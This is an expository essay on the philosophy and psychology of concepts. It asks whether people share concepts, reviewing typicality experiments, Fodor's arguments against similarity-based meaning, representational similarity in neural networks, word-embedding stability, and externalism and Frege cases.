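Some, but not most, of the disagreement between people arises because each person's own judgements are inconsistent. If students' judgements correlate at .80 with their own a week later and at .50 with each other's, the standard correction for inconsistency raises the correlation between students only to about .63.

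Earlier researchers had reported agreement of about .9. Barsalou explains that they compared group averages, and averaging cancels out individual differences. If individuals correlate at .5, the averages of two groups of ten correlate at about .91. A psychologist who looks only at averages could easily conclude that everyone has the same prototype.

Barsalou concluded that people don't retrieve a fixed concept from memory but build a temporary one to suit the situation. A review of this debate, *Typicality: Stable Structures and Flexible Functions*, argues that what people store in memory can be stable even though what they draw on varies with the task. This would explain why students' judgements change from week to week but remain recognisable.

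### Abstract words and happy faces

Finches and furniture are concrete, and people probably differ more about abstract things. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared 20 adults on 90 words, using their ratings of how the words were related and the brain activity each word evoked. On both measures, people differed more on the more abstract words. This would make generalisations about people who want freedom or think they have been treated unfairly harder to defend than "thirsty people seek water".

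But concrete words don't produce the same brain activity in everyone either. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual*, analysed brain scans of people listening to four stories. Each person's brain responded to the words' concreteness in a way that was stable across the stories and relatively distinctive of that person.

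Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tested whether people disagree only about borderline cases. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, with each person changing one feature and passing the face on. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in 1,028 of these faces. Raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when the face was ambiguous, but they disagreed more about how happy the happy faces were than about how happy the ambiguous ones were. So people also differ about clear cases, though mostly about how well "happy" fits a happy face and less about whether "sad" does.

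### Different concepts, or different conceptions?

Machery uses "concept" to mean the body of information about a thing that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when judging it. In that sense, the number of clusters that Marti and colleagues found is a rough count of the different concepts of penguins that people have.

Fodor would say that the clusters are different conceptions of one concept. For Fodor (2004), having the concept DOG is being able to think about dogs as such, regardless of what one knows about them. On his view, someone who thinks seals are like penguins and someone who thinks they are like whales are both thinking about seals. As we have seen, he also doubts that any procedure that separates his DOG from Aristotle's is a good measure of concepts.

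More measurements of this sort won't settle the matter. Both sides expect people to have different beliefs about penguins, so neither would have to change its position if there were fifty clusters rather than ten. But if Fodor doesn't count differences in people's similarity judgements as evidence against a shared concept, he can't count agreement in those judgements as evidence for one. He then has to rest his case on intuitions about Aristotle and on psychology's need for shared contents.

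Some findings bear on the question indirectly. If the features a person connects with a concept make it the concept it is, they should affect what she applies it to. Hampton and Alessia Passanisi tested this by having students judge how typical various items were of six categories and how important various features were for belonging to them. Pairs of students who agreed about which features were important for being a sport, for instance, were no more likely than other pairs to agree about which sports were typical. The students weren't just answering randomly, because the pattern of who agreed with whom was partly stable when they repeated the task a week or two later. Hampton also mentions that among members of scientific societies for the study of behaviour, people's views about what defines "behaviour" often contradicted their views about which examples count.

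This is awkward for the view that people's beliefs about defining features fix what their concepts apply to. It isn't decisive, because the measure of who agreed with whom was not very reliable, and a later study with a different method did find a connection. In that study, people listed features for a category and then picked out its members from pictures. The features a person listed predicted that person's choices better than they predicted other people's.

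Some of the variation may have little to do with particular concepts. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, made people choose between two kinds of similarity. For example, a lion is like a horse in that both are mammals, but it may seem closer to an alligator in other respects, such as its way of life. In a further experiment with 80 people, those who preferred to compare animals by biological category also tended to compare artefacts by category, saying that a train is more like a motorcycle than a platform. The correlation was only .33, so a general habit explains at most part of the variation. Where it does, two people who disagree about seals may know the same things about them but take "similar" to mean different things.

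The instability within each person is also a problem for the view that these measurements distinguish concepts. Bellezza's students gave definitions that correlated at only about .5 with their own definitions a week earlier. If a difference of that size means a different concept, many of the students had new concepts within the week. Marti and colleagues avoid this result by using each person's own consistency as the standard for a match, but they measured consistency within a single session. People would presumably have been less consistent over a week, and with a looser standard some of the clusters would merge.

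If two people had the same information about some birds, could see them clearly, and still disagreed about which ones were penguins, that could show on anyone's theory that they had different concepts. Even Fodor would have to accept this, because he holds that a concept must apply to penguins to be the concept PENGUIN. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, however, people disagreed mainly about borderline cases like bookends, where there may be no correct answer. Nor would applying a word to all the same things be enough to show that two people share a concept, because someone who thinks that conceptual role matters can still say that their concepts differ, just as Oedipus had two ways of thinking of one woman.

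### Does the variation spoil predictions?

None of these experiments tested people in a situation like the one with a dangerous dog behind a gate. The closest is a guessing game that Duan and Lupyan ran, in which one person saw a word such as "crocodile" and wrote three clues, and another person tried to guess the word. Pairs did better when they had similar preferences between the two kinds of similarity, so the differences do have some effect outside rating tasks. However, the effect only just reached statistical significance, and the guessers couldn't ask questions, as people usually can in conversation.

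Duan and Lupyan also describe a case where differences in understanding clearly affect what people do. A US government survey asks, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" When researchers asked people how they had understood it, about half had counted only puffs they inhaled, while the others had counted all puffs. Twenty-three percent had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54% had counted any cigarette they took even one puff of. Two people with the same smoking history could therefore honestly give opposite answers.

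Whether people's different understandings matter depends on what they differ about. In philosophers' examples, the differences often don't affect what people would do or expect. Lalumera observes that people with different knowledge of dogs will still run from a large growling one, and won't offer a hungry one a stick of celery. People who disagree about whether seals are graceful would presumably still expect one to be slippery to pick up.

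Intentional generalisations can also tolerate some differences in understanding because, as in the gate example, they cover people however they came by the belief and the desire. Two voters may have very different conceptions of Donald Trump, but if both believe that he is on the ballot and want to vote for him, they will mark the same name. Their conceptions help to explain why they want to vote for him, and would matter a great deal in predicting *whether* each of them will want to.

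This protection is weaker for abstract contents. Two employees may both want fair pay, but one may think fairness means equal pay for equal hours while the other thinks it means more pay for better work. A manager who knows only that they both want fair pay can predict that they will complain if they think they aren't getting it, but not what either will ask for.

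## Is it enough if concepts are similar rather than the same?

Most people in these experiments understood seals or furniture in ways that overlapped a good deal but did not match. Perhaps overlap is enough for the same psychological generalisations to apply. The generalisation about the gate could cover anyone whose belief is *similar enough* to the belief that a dangerous dog is behind it. It would then not matter if the breeder, the phobic and the islander had slightly different concepts of dogs.

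Many philosophers and psychologists have held that similarity is enough. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thinks that the meaning of a concept depends on how people use it in perception, reasoning and action, and that we say what other people mean by translating their words into our own. In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), he explains that this translation is a matter of similarity rather than strict equivalence. He has extended the point to concepts and beliefs, and sees no reason why explaining behaviour should require more than similarity. In 1984, the psychologists Edward Smith, Douglas Medin and Lance Rips accepted that the information people use to categorise things can't give everyone the same concepts, but suggested that it might give them similar ones.

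On this proposal, "whoever believes P does A" becomes "whoever has a belief similar to P does A". Perhaps surprisingly, Fodor has no quarrel with laws of the second kind. For all he knows, every powerful psychological generalisation has that form. His complaint is that nobody has explained what it is for two beliefs to be similar without assuming that people share some beliefs outright. (He reports that the loose talk on this subject makes him grind his teeth.)

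### George Washington's false teeth

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that George Washington was the first American president, was the father of his country and cut down a cherry tree. Ann thinks he wore false teeth and Ben thinks he didn't. We would naturally say they have similar but different concepts of Washington. We could measure the similarity by counting the propositions about him that they both believe and those they disagree about, perhaps weighting some more than others.

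Fodor then asks whether Ann and Ben literally share the beliefs on which they agree, such as the belief that Washington was the first president. If they do, the theory depends on shared contents, which similarity was supposed to replace. If their beliefs are merely similar, the theorist has to explain that similarity too. She might count up what Ann and Ben agree on about presidents, but the same question arises about those beliefs, so she never explains what similarity is.

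Fodor thinks sameness doesn't have a corresponding problem. Two things are identical if and only if they have all their properties in common. This applies to contents as much as to anything else, and it doesn't mention similarity. One could treat similarity of content as basic and not explain it, but Fodor replies that one could then just as well treat sameness of content as basic.

Harman says that a good translation preserves certain aspects of how people use a word. For "dog", these presumably include that it implies "animal" and that it doesn't apply to ice cubes. Fodor points out that a translator then has to know when two words have the same implications and apply to the same things, so Harman's account still relies on sameness.

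More technical accounts of similarity run into the same difficulty. One of them compares how probable people think various propositions are. Ann and Ben are both confident that Franklin Roosevelt was president and that presidents command the armed forces. Ann is almost certain that Millard Fillmore was president, while Ben, who knows less history, puts the chance at 7%. These figures give us a measure of how alike their concepts of a president are, but they apply to a single proposition, that Fillmore was president, which both people must be able to think. If Ben's thought about Fillmore were only similar to Ann's, his 7% and her near certainty would apply to different propositions.

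Another account treats concepts as lists of features and counts them as similar to the extent that the lists overlap. "Has a tail" can appear on both Ann's and Ben's lists for cats only if they attribute the same property to cats. A third account treats concepts as positions in a space with many dimensions. If Ann thinks Richard Nixon was more of a crook than Ben does, her concept of Nixon lies further along the dimension for crookedness. This comparison requires Ben to have a dimension that also stands for crookedness.

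Fodor's argument is very effective against a strict holist who appeals to similarity, because she thinks both that similarity consists of overlapping beliefs and that no two people ever share a content. Others can accept the first half of the dilemma without much difficulty. If Ann and Ben share the concepts PRESIDENT and TOOTH, we can use those to say how similar their concepts of Washington are, and a generalisation can then cover everyone whose concept of Washington is similar enough. Publicity would hold for some concepts and only approximately for the rest. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why whatever makes people's concepts of Washington differ doesn't also make their concepts of PRESIDENT differ. This is the old problem of distinguishing the beliefs that matter to a concept from those that don't.

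The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism mentions a way of counting shared beliefs that doesn't need such a line. Two people's beliefs could count as the same if they are true under the same conditions. If a husband and wife both think that cats are smaller than dogs, their beliefs are true under the same conditions, whatever else each of them associates with cats. We could then count how many such beliefs they share. This isn't circular, but it makes similarity depend on what people's words and thoughts refer to, and we must be able to settle that without first comparing their beliefs.

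Even with a satisfactory way of counting, people's beliefs may not be very similar. The same entry gives the example of Omaha. Someone who grew up there and someone who has never been there have hardly any beliefs about it in common. Bilgrami's idea of counting only the beliefs that matter in a given situation would help here, since two people booking flights to Omaha can ignore the streets and schools that only one of them remembers.

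### Comparing distances instead of beliefs

All of these accounts compare two people belief by belief or dimension by dimension. Another approach compares them without first matching up their beliefs or dimensions.

The appeal to similarity grew out of a dispute about the brain. The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, identifies concepts with points, regions or paths in a space of possible brain states, a view he calls state-space semantics. Each neuron in a group supplies one dimension, and its level of activity gives the position along that dimension. Three neurons give a three-dimensional space, and a real brain area gives one with a vast number of dimensions. Things that a system treats as alike produce nearby points.

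Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can occupy similar positions only if the people have the same space, and hence the same dimensions. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they give the example of someone who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. Someone else has never heard of Guadalajara, so her concept of Nebraska has no position on the dimension of closeness to it. They say the theory doesn't determine how similar the two concepts are, because it doesn't define similarity between spaces with different dimensions. The dimensions might also carry different weights for different people. One person may think being well read matters in a philosopher but not in an engineer, and another may think the reverse.

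Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions needn't match. Their method is to present the same items to both systems, record the internal state that each item produces, and measure the distance between the states for every pair of items within each system. With *m* items, each system has a list of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The *representational similarity* of the two systems is the correlation between their lists.

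For example, suppose we present a dog, a cat and a bird to three systems and find these distances:

| Pair | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Dog and bird | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Cat and bird | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Correlation with System 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

System 2 doubles every distance in System 1, so the two correlate perfectly. Both put the dog near the cat and the bird far away. System 3 puts the dog next to the bird instead. Subtracting the average distance, 10/3, from each entry gives (−7/3, 2/3, 5/3) for System 1 and (5/3, −7/3, 2/3) for System 3. The products of the matching entries add up to −39/9, and the squares in each list add up to 78/9, so the correlation between Systems 1 and 3 is −39/78, or −0.5.

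The systems don't need to have the same number of neurons. System 1 could have three and System 2 three million. One space can also be a rotated, shifted, mirrored or enlarged version of the other, because these changes preserve relative distances.

### Networks that see colours differently

Laakso and Cottrell tried out their measure on small artificial neural networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The raw data were measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. They fed these to the networks in four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

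- The "real" format gave each network 12 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of 12 wavelengths.
- The "binary" format wrote the same 12 measurements as strings of eight zeros and ones.
- The "gaussian" format spread each measurement over five input units.
- The "sequential" format left out the measurements and gave each sample a three-digit serial number. The samples were in order of colour, so the numbers still carried some information about it.

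They trained five networks on each format. Each network had three hidden units, the units between input and output, and they compared the patterns of activity in these units across networks. Networks trained on the same format correlated at more than 0.87, even though they started from different random settings. Networks trained on the real, binary and gaussian formats correlated with one another at more than 0.8, and somewhat less with the sequential networks.

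Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. The distances between samples in the real format correlated almost perfectly with those in the gaussian format, so it would have been surprising if the trained networks had differed much. The binary format is a better test because its inputs correlated with the other two at only about 0.6, and the trained networks were more similar to each other than their inputs were.

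In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the real format (now with all 61 measurements) and a version of the sequential format. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the correlation between networks trained on the same format averaged 0.934, and the number of hidden units made very little difference. Between networks trained on different formats, the correlation was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

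Laakso and Cottrell conclude that their measure is the robust criterion of similarity that Fodor and Lepore had asked for. It does answer the narrower objection that spaces with different dimensions can't be compared. But the training did a good deal to make the networks similar. All of them were trained to give the same five answers, which pushes any network towards keeping reds together and away from blues. Nobody trains the breeder and the islander on a common set of answers about dogs, although growing up with a language may have a similar effect.

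The figure of 0.3 is also relevant to psychological generalisations. The networks in the second experiment had learned to sort colours, whichever format they used. So "when it gets a red sample, it tends to answer 'red'" was true of networks whose internal distances were only weakly related. A generalisation about what systems do can apparently hold when representational similarity is low, and in such cases this kind of similarity isn't what makes it hold.

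### What happens to a word when the texts change?

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that had finished learning, but people keep learning, and strict holism implies that each new belief changes all of a person's concepts. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) tests how large such changes are in models that represent each word by the words that appear near it.

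The simplest of these models counts how often words occur near each other. In their made-up example, "dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times, near "bark" 77 times and near "wing" 3 times, so its position is (50, 77, 3). "Cat" is at (48, 4, 2) and "bird" at (0, 10, 47). One standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two positions, which is 1 when they lie in the same direction and 0 when they lie at right angles. The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

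Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two ways a word can be unstable. Its coordinates can change, which is *absolute* instability, or its distances from other words can change, which is *differential* instability. Rotating the whole space gives every word new coordinates but leaves the distances between words unchanged. They argue that only differential instability matters for communication, because a word's meaning in these models depends on its relations to other words.

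They first used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but a vocabulary of only about 5,300. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has fewer than 1,500 words. "Know" appears 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Nearly every similarity score for "know" changed, but only by tiny amounts. Its score with "understand", for instance, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. The nine nearest neighbours of "know" were the same words in the same order.

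The results for "glass" were very different. Stein uses the word only twice in her novel, where its nearest neighbours were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Hemingway uses it five times in his story, which is set in a café. After Grindrod and colleagues added the story, the nearest neighbours were "saucer", "waiter" and "table", and none of the nine original neighbours remained on the list.

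The second test was much bigger. They trained a model called Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then trained it again on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added another 21 million words. Word2vec learns to predict missing words from the words around them, and doesn't simply count. "Can" kept its ten nearest neighbours, and only the last two swapped places. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, gained "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics" and lost three others. (Word2vec starts from random settings, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with philosophy.)

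These are small models of word use, much simpler than current large language models, and they have no desires to act on. Still, they are holistic, and learning something new does not disrupt them. Almost every word's position changes, but words with a long history of use hardly move in relation to one another. Rare words move more easily. If people are like this, the islander's concept of dogs should be the least stable of the three, because he has had the least to do with them. One afternoon with a real dog could change it a great deal, as a few pages of Hemingway changed the representation of "glass".

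However, in both tests the larger collection of texts contained the smaller one. This is a reasonable model of one person before and after learning something, but a worse model of two people, who may have had quite different experiences. The breeder's experience of dogs, for example, doesn't include all of the phobic's.

The models also answer Fodor's question about what has to be the same. To compare neighbours before and after, we have to recognise "understand" as the same word in both lists, but we can do that by its spelling, without assuming that it means the same thing in both. In the counting model the dimensions record how often words occur together, and in Word2vec they have no straightforward interpretation. They don't stand for properties like crookedness in either model. So similarity can be defined without presupposing shared contents. The definition still presupposes a way of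 pairing up the things to be compared, and spelling is a fairly crude guide, since "chat" means "cat" in French but a conversation in English.

### Who puts the labels on?

Laakso and Cottrell paired their networks' internal states by what had caused them, so the state that a red sample produced in one network was paired with the state that the same sample produced in the other. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looks like cheating if the aim is to define sameness of meaning by internal structure alone, since the pairing relies on links to the outside world. Churchland concedes that the measurement can't be made without some initial pairing. But he maintains that the pairing doesn't require knowing what caused each state, because the geometry of the two sets of points representing the states is enough to match them up.

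Similarity isn't enough in the case of the dog, the cat and the bird. Suppose we remove the labels from Systems 1 and 3 and look for the pairing that makes their distances agree best. Each system has distances of 1, 4 and 5, so there is a perfect match, with a correlation of 1 instead of the −0.5 we found with labels. This match pairs the state that cats produce in System 1 with the state that dogs produce in System 3, System 1's dog state with System 3's bird state, and System 1's bird state with System 3's cat state.

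A defender of geometry could say that three points are too few, and that with hundreds of irregularly spaced points only one pairing would fit well. This may often be true in practice, but it depends on the points being irregular. Five colours spaced evenly around a circle fit onto themselves perfectly in ten ways, five by turning the circle and five more by flipping it over. Even a unique best match would not make the states that dogs cause in System 3 into thoughts about cats. If System 3 were an animal that ran away whenever dogs put it in that state, we would predict its behaviour much better by saying that it was afraid of dogs than afraid of cats.

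In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, James Garson accepts that Churchland has met the objection about different numbers of neurons. But he doubts that similarity alone can meet the requirements of a traditional theory of meaning, which include fixing what words stand for. He adds that most connectionists who favour similarity reject many of the assumptions behind those requirements and hope to build a different sort of theory. Churchland is one of them, since he denies that reference is as central as philosophers have traditionally held. For "thirsty people seek water", however, it matters considerably whether a person's state is about water or about something else that occupies the same place in a similar pattern.

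Fodor and Lepore make a related criticism. Each dimension of Laakso and Cottrell's spaces corresponds to a unit in a network, and a position specifies only how active each unit is. A space of meanings would have dimensions that stand for properties, such as hardness or weight. They accuse Churchland of confusing the two kinds of space and of assuming, without argument, that systems with similar patterns of activity have thoughts with similar contents. He does need that assumption, and although it will seem obvious to someone who already believes that content consists in relations of distance, he gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

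One of their counterexamples is less convincing. Suppose one person thinks about rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person uses those dimensions and more, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of rocks could match on the three shared dimensions but would hardly be similar. This counts against comparing only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses distances in the whole of each space, where the second person's concept of rocks would presumably be closer to her concepts of animals.

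The difference might still be very hard to detect. With 100 items there are 4,950 distances, and only 99 of them involve rocks, so two people could have very different concepts of rocks and still have a very high overall correlation. To find out whether the islander falls under a generalisation about dogs, we would have to look at the distances between dogs and other things, rather than at his overall representational similarity to the breeder.

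Doing so may bring back the problem with Omaha. Garson describes an objection by the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón, who argues that two people will have different information about their grandmothers' names, ages, looks and characters, so the patterns of activity in their brains are bound to be very different. Yet the generalisation "people who hear that their grandmother is ill tend to get in touch with her" seems to cover them both. Garson calls this a truly deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states, and leaves it to future research.

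### Similar in which respect?

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity would be of no use to psychology even if someone could define it, because people's actions often depend on small differences between very similar things. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a zircon cut to look like one. A man can care a great deal about which of two twins he marries. An important purpose of having a mind is to notice the difference between a landscape with a hungry tiger in it and the same landscape without one, though the two are quite similar.

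They use these examples against a similarity version of the principle that people do what they think will get them what they want. If a woman wants a diamond and believes that going to a certain shop will get her something *similar* to a diamond, it doesn't follow that she will go. This is right, but the similarity theorist can agree, because similarity was supposed to replace sameness only *between* people. As we saw with Horgan and Woodward's principle, what a person wants and what she thinks she will get still have to be the same within her own mind.

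The examples also cause problems when we compare different people. Suppose the breeder has a sister who has worked with her for thirty years. They agree about almost everything to do with dogs, but the sister has met the dog behind the gate and believes that it is friendly. If we count all their beliefs, the sister is far more similar to the breeder than the islander is. But the sister opens the gate, while the breeder and the islander leave it shut. Grouping people by overall similarity would therefore put the breeder with her sister, even though she acts like the islander.

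Similarity has to be similarity in some respect, so a psychologist must choose the right one. In this case it is obviously whether the person expects the dog to bite. But if the breeder, the phobic and the islander all expect it to bite, they seem to share that expectation, and Fodor will ask whether they literally do. The psychologist could instead define the relevant respects by what people go on to do, so that two beliefs are similar enough if both lead people to leave the gate shut. This avoids appealing to shared contents, but it reduces the generalisation to the claim that people leave the gate shut if their beliefs make them leave it shut.

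### How similar is similar enough?

Grindrod and colleagues apply a version of this worry to communication. If a speaker and hearer only need similar meanings, we should be able to say how similar the meanings must be. They give two possible answers.

The first answer is that successful communication is a matter of degree. Someone who is cooking asks a guest whether he likes peas. He says yes, but is dismayed to be given marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. They had always understood "peas" a little differently, but the difference only counted as a failure when he was served the peas. The second answer is that there may be a threshold, which we would have to discover by observing when people complain that they have misunderstood each other, because we couldn't work it out from the structure of the model.

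Grindrod and colleagues limit their defence to communication, and acknowledge that instability may cause problems elsewhere. Their first answer is fairly easy to adapt to psychological laws. A law could say that people are *more likely* to leave the gate shut the closer their belief is to a given standard, rather than that everyone above a certain level of similarity will do so. Many respectable laws in medicine and psychology have this form, which needs no threshold.

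The second answer can be adapted too, as long as the threshold isn't set separately for each prediction. Psychologists could measure how people's concepts of dogs relate to their other concepts, find the level of similarity at which people start to behave differently in one set of situations, and use that level to predict what they do in others. If the predictions came true, the law would not be empty. The nearest thing to such a test so far is Duan and Lupyan's guessing game, where similarity had a barely significant effect.

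Another difficulty is that similarity, unlike sameness, is not transitive. One thing can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each answer ten yes-or-no questions about dogs. Ben disagrees with Ann only about the first two questions and with Carol only about the last two. Ann and Ben share eight beliefs out of ten, and so do Ben and Carol, but Ann and Carol share only six.

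Now suppose that sharing eight beliefs is similar enough. A law about everyone whose concept is similar to Ben's covers all three. A law about everyone whose concept is similar to Ann's leaves out Carol, and one about everyone whose concept is similar to Carol's leaves out Ann. If Ann and Carol are psychologists and each writes "people who believe that a dangerous dog is behind the gate leave it shut", they have stated different laws, and Ann's could be true while Carol's is false.

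Lowering the standard to six beliefs would bring these three together, but would only postpone the problem. We could also group everyone connected by a chain of similar people. But in a chain of six people, where each shares eight beliefs with the next, the first and the last may disagree about all ten questions. Their beliefs about dogs are then unlikely to bring them both under any interesting law.

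Harman accepts that sameness of meaning, as he understands it, isn't transitive. This may be tolerable for translation, where everyone knows that a translation of a translation can drift from the original. Laws can also use relations of this kind. People whose height is close to two metres tend to bump their heads on old door frames, even though closeness in height isn't transitive. This law works because two metres is a fixed standard, and anyone can measure how far a person's height is from it. A similarity law about dangerous dogs needs a fixed standard too. The psychologist has to be able to tell her readers which belief she is measuring everyone's distance from, but their concepts of dogs may be no closer to hers than Carol's is to Ann's.

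## Is it enough if thinkers refer to the same thing?

A law about people whose beliefs are close to some standard needs a standard that everyone can identify, and dogs themselves could be that standard. If the content of a concept is just its reference, then the breeder, the phobic and the islander all believe that a dangerous dog is behind the gate, whatever else they believe. The generalisation would cover all three without anyone having to measure how similar their beliefs are.

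### Locked onto dogs

This only works if something other than a thinker's beliefs about dogs makes her concept refer to dogs. Fodor's theory, *informational atomism*, meets this condition. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, divides it into two theses. One is that a concept's content consists entirely of lawful relations between the mind and the world. The other is that the concepts we express with single words have no internal structure.

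On this theory, according to Jacob, someone has the concept DOG if her brain is "locked onto" the property of being a dog, so that, by a law of nature, dogs cause her to think DOG. She doesn't need the concept ANIMAL, even though all dogs are animals. Similarly, Fodor thinks that someone can have the concept TWO without the concept PRIME, although two is a prime number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that atomists usually reject the first premise of the argument for holism, that inferences help to fix meaning. They then don't need to say which inferences do so.

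Beliefs still matter on this theory, but only because they help maintain the link. The breeder's link depends on what she knows about growls, and the phobic's on what he remembers about paws. The islander's link depends on other people. A dog in the garden leads its owner to put up a sign, and the sign leads the islander to think DOG. Mercury and digital thermometers also work differently, but both measure temperature because temperature controls their readings.

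Nobody's link between dogs and the concept DOG is perfect. At dusk, a fox may cause the phobic to think DOG, so Fodor has to explain why his concept refers only to dogs and not also to dimly lit foxes. Fodor answers that the fox's connection to the concept depends on the dog's. Foxes wouldn't make the phobic think DOG if dogs didn't, but dogs would still do so if he learned to recognise foxes. Jacob suspects that this answer presupposes the difference between correct and mistaken uses of a concept, which Fodor was trying to explain. That would be a serious problem for Fodor's project of explaining content in non-mental terms, but it is less serious for psychological generalisations, which require only that people do refer to the same things, however they manage it.

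### Elms, joints and experts

The islander might not recognise a dog if one walked past him. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this kind of ignorance was normal. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community where some people could tell them apart. He called this the *division of linguistic labour*. On this view, the islander's word "dog" refers to dogs partly because people like the breeder know which animals are dogs.

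Tyler Burge made a similar point about beliefs. In his example, which Onofri discusses, a patient knows a lot about arthritis and correctly believes that he has it in his wrists and ankles. But he also thinks he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints, and he believes her. If conceptual role determined content, the patient and the doctor would have had different beliefs even about his ankles. Burge thinks it is more natural to say that both believed he had arthritis in his ankles, and that the patient also had a false belief about his thigh.

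This is *social externalism*, the view that what a person's concepts are about depends partly on how other people in the community use the associated words. On this view, generalisations such as "people who think they have arthritis, and want relief, ask for treatment" still cover the patient despite his mistake. Likewise, if the phobic thought that hyenas were dogs, he would be wrong about hyenas, but he would still have the concept DOG, and the generalisation about the gate would still apply to him.

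Fodor agrees that people with little knowledge can have these concepts, but he doesn't think that the experts' knowledge is part of the content. Astronomers use telescopes to find out about stars, but telescopes aren't part of what "star" means. Likewise, someone can ask a botanist whether a tree is an elm or a beech without the botanist's knowledge being part of what "elm" means. As Jacob reports, Fodor calls this "not Marxist division of labor in semantics, but capitalist exploitation in epistemology". The disagreement makes little difference to who has the concept. On either view, the islander has the concept DOG because of his connections to people who know more than he does, and his beliefs don't have to match theirs.

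### When two concepts have one reference

Behaviour can differ even when reference is the same, which is a problem for relying on reference alone. Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman comics, doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. *Two constraints on a theory of concepts* (2016), an earlier paper by Onofri, describes her as having two concepts, SUPERMAN and CLARK KENT, that refer to one man. Her situation is a *Frege case*, like that of Oedipus.

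One psychological generalisation is that people who want to interview Superman, and believe that he is in the next room, go next door. Lois badly wants the interview and knows that Clark is in the next room, but she stays at her desk. If contents are references, she has both the desire and the belief, so the generalisation wrongly predicts that she will go next door.

The same thing could happen at the gate. Suppose the islander read a French children's book about a *chien* and came to think that *chiens* were harmless animals, something like hares. The garden's owner tells him that there is a *chien* behind the gate, and he walks in. If we describe his attitudes only by what they refer to, he believes that a dog is there and that dogs bite, and he wants not to be bitten.

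The same problem can arise with a single name, as in a case Saul Kripke described. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist. Later he hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski and, because he doubts that politicians have musical talent, wrongly concludes that this was a different man. Suppose Peter had lived at the time, wanted the pianist's autograph, and heard that Paderewski would be speaking at a political rally. He would have stayed at home, although he wanted Paderewski's autograph and knew where Paderewski would be.

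In *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, Duhau Girola (2012) gives an example in which the descriptions don't differ either. Bob thinks that there were two people called Albert Einstein, and his only belief about each is that he was a famous German physicist of the twentieth century. Bob therefore has two concepts of one man, with the same name and description.

### Adding a mental symbol

Fodor therefore adds something to reference. In the notation that Stainton and Viger (2000) use, a concept is a pair (R, M), where R is what the concept refers to and M is a mode of presentation, meaning whatever distinguishes it from other concepts with the same reference. For Frege, M is an abstract sense. For Fodor, it is a symbol in the language of thought. Lois has two mental symbols for one man, rather as an office might keep two files on one customer. Peter too has two symbols, even though he would pronounce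 them alike. (Fodor defended this solution in a book of 2008, but *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of what he says there about Frege's problem is mistaken.)

This explains how Lois can be rational and stay at her desk. But Aydede points out in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles* (1998) that it doesn't yet explain how she can share a concept with anyone else. To share SUPERMAN with her colleague Jimmy Olsen, she must have a mental symbol that refers to the same man as his and is of the same type. We therefore still need an account of what makes symbols in two heads the same type.

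Reference can't settle whether two symbols are of the same type, because Lois's own two symbols have the same reference and Fodor needs them to be of different types. Physical form doesn't seem to help either, since nobody expects Lois's symbol and Jimmy's to be physically alike in the way that two printed copies of a word are. That leaves the symbols' roles in thought. But Fodor argued against conceptual role on the grounds that people don't share such roles, so if he groups symbols by role, his theory fails his own test of publicity.

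Perhaps mental symbols have something like a spelling, which people could share even if they draw different inferences. Aydede replies that ordinary spelling depends on the shapes of letters, and that nobody has explained what it would mean for neurons in different brains to spell the same word. The only workable explanation seems to be that symbols are alike if they tend to cause, and be caused by, the same other symbols. For example, the symbol for dogs would tend to cause the symbol for animals. But these causal links are inferences, so whether people share a spelling would again depend on which inferences they draw.

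Fodor could retreat and say that people share only the reference, and that this is enough for psychological laws. He would then have to accept that these laws do not explain what happens in Frege cases, and he largely does. He treats Oedipus as an exception to a generalisation that holds other things being equal, just as a bird with a broken wing is an exception to "birds fly". Jacob objects that Fodor has to regard such cases as aberrations, a kind of irrationality. Oedipus was ignorant of a fact, which is not irrational.

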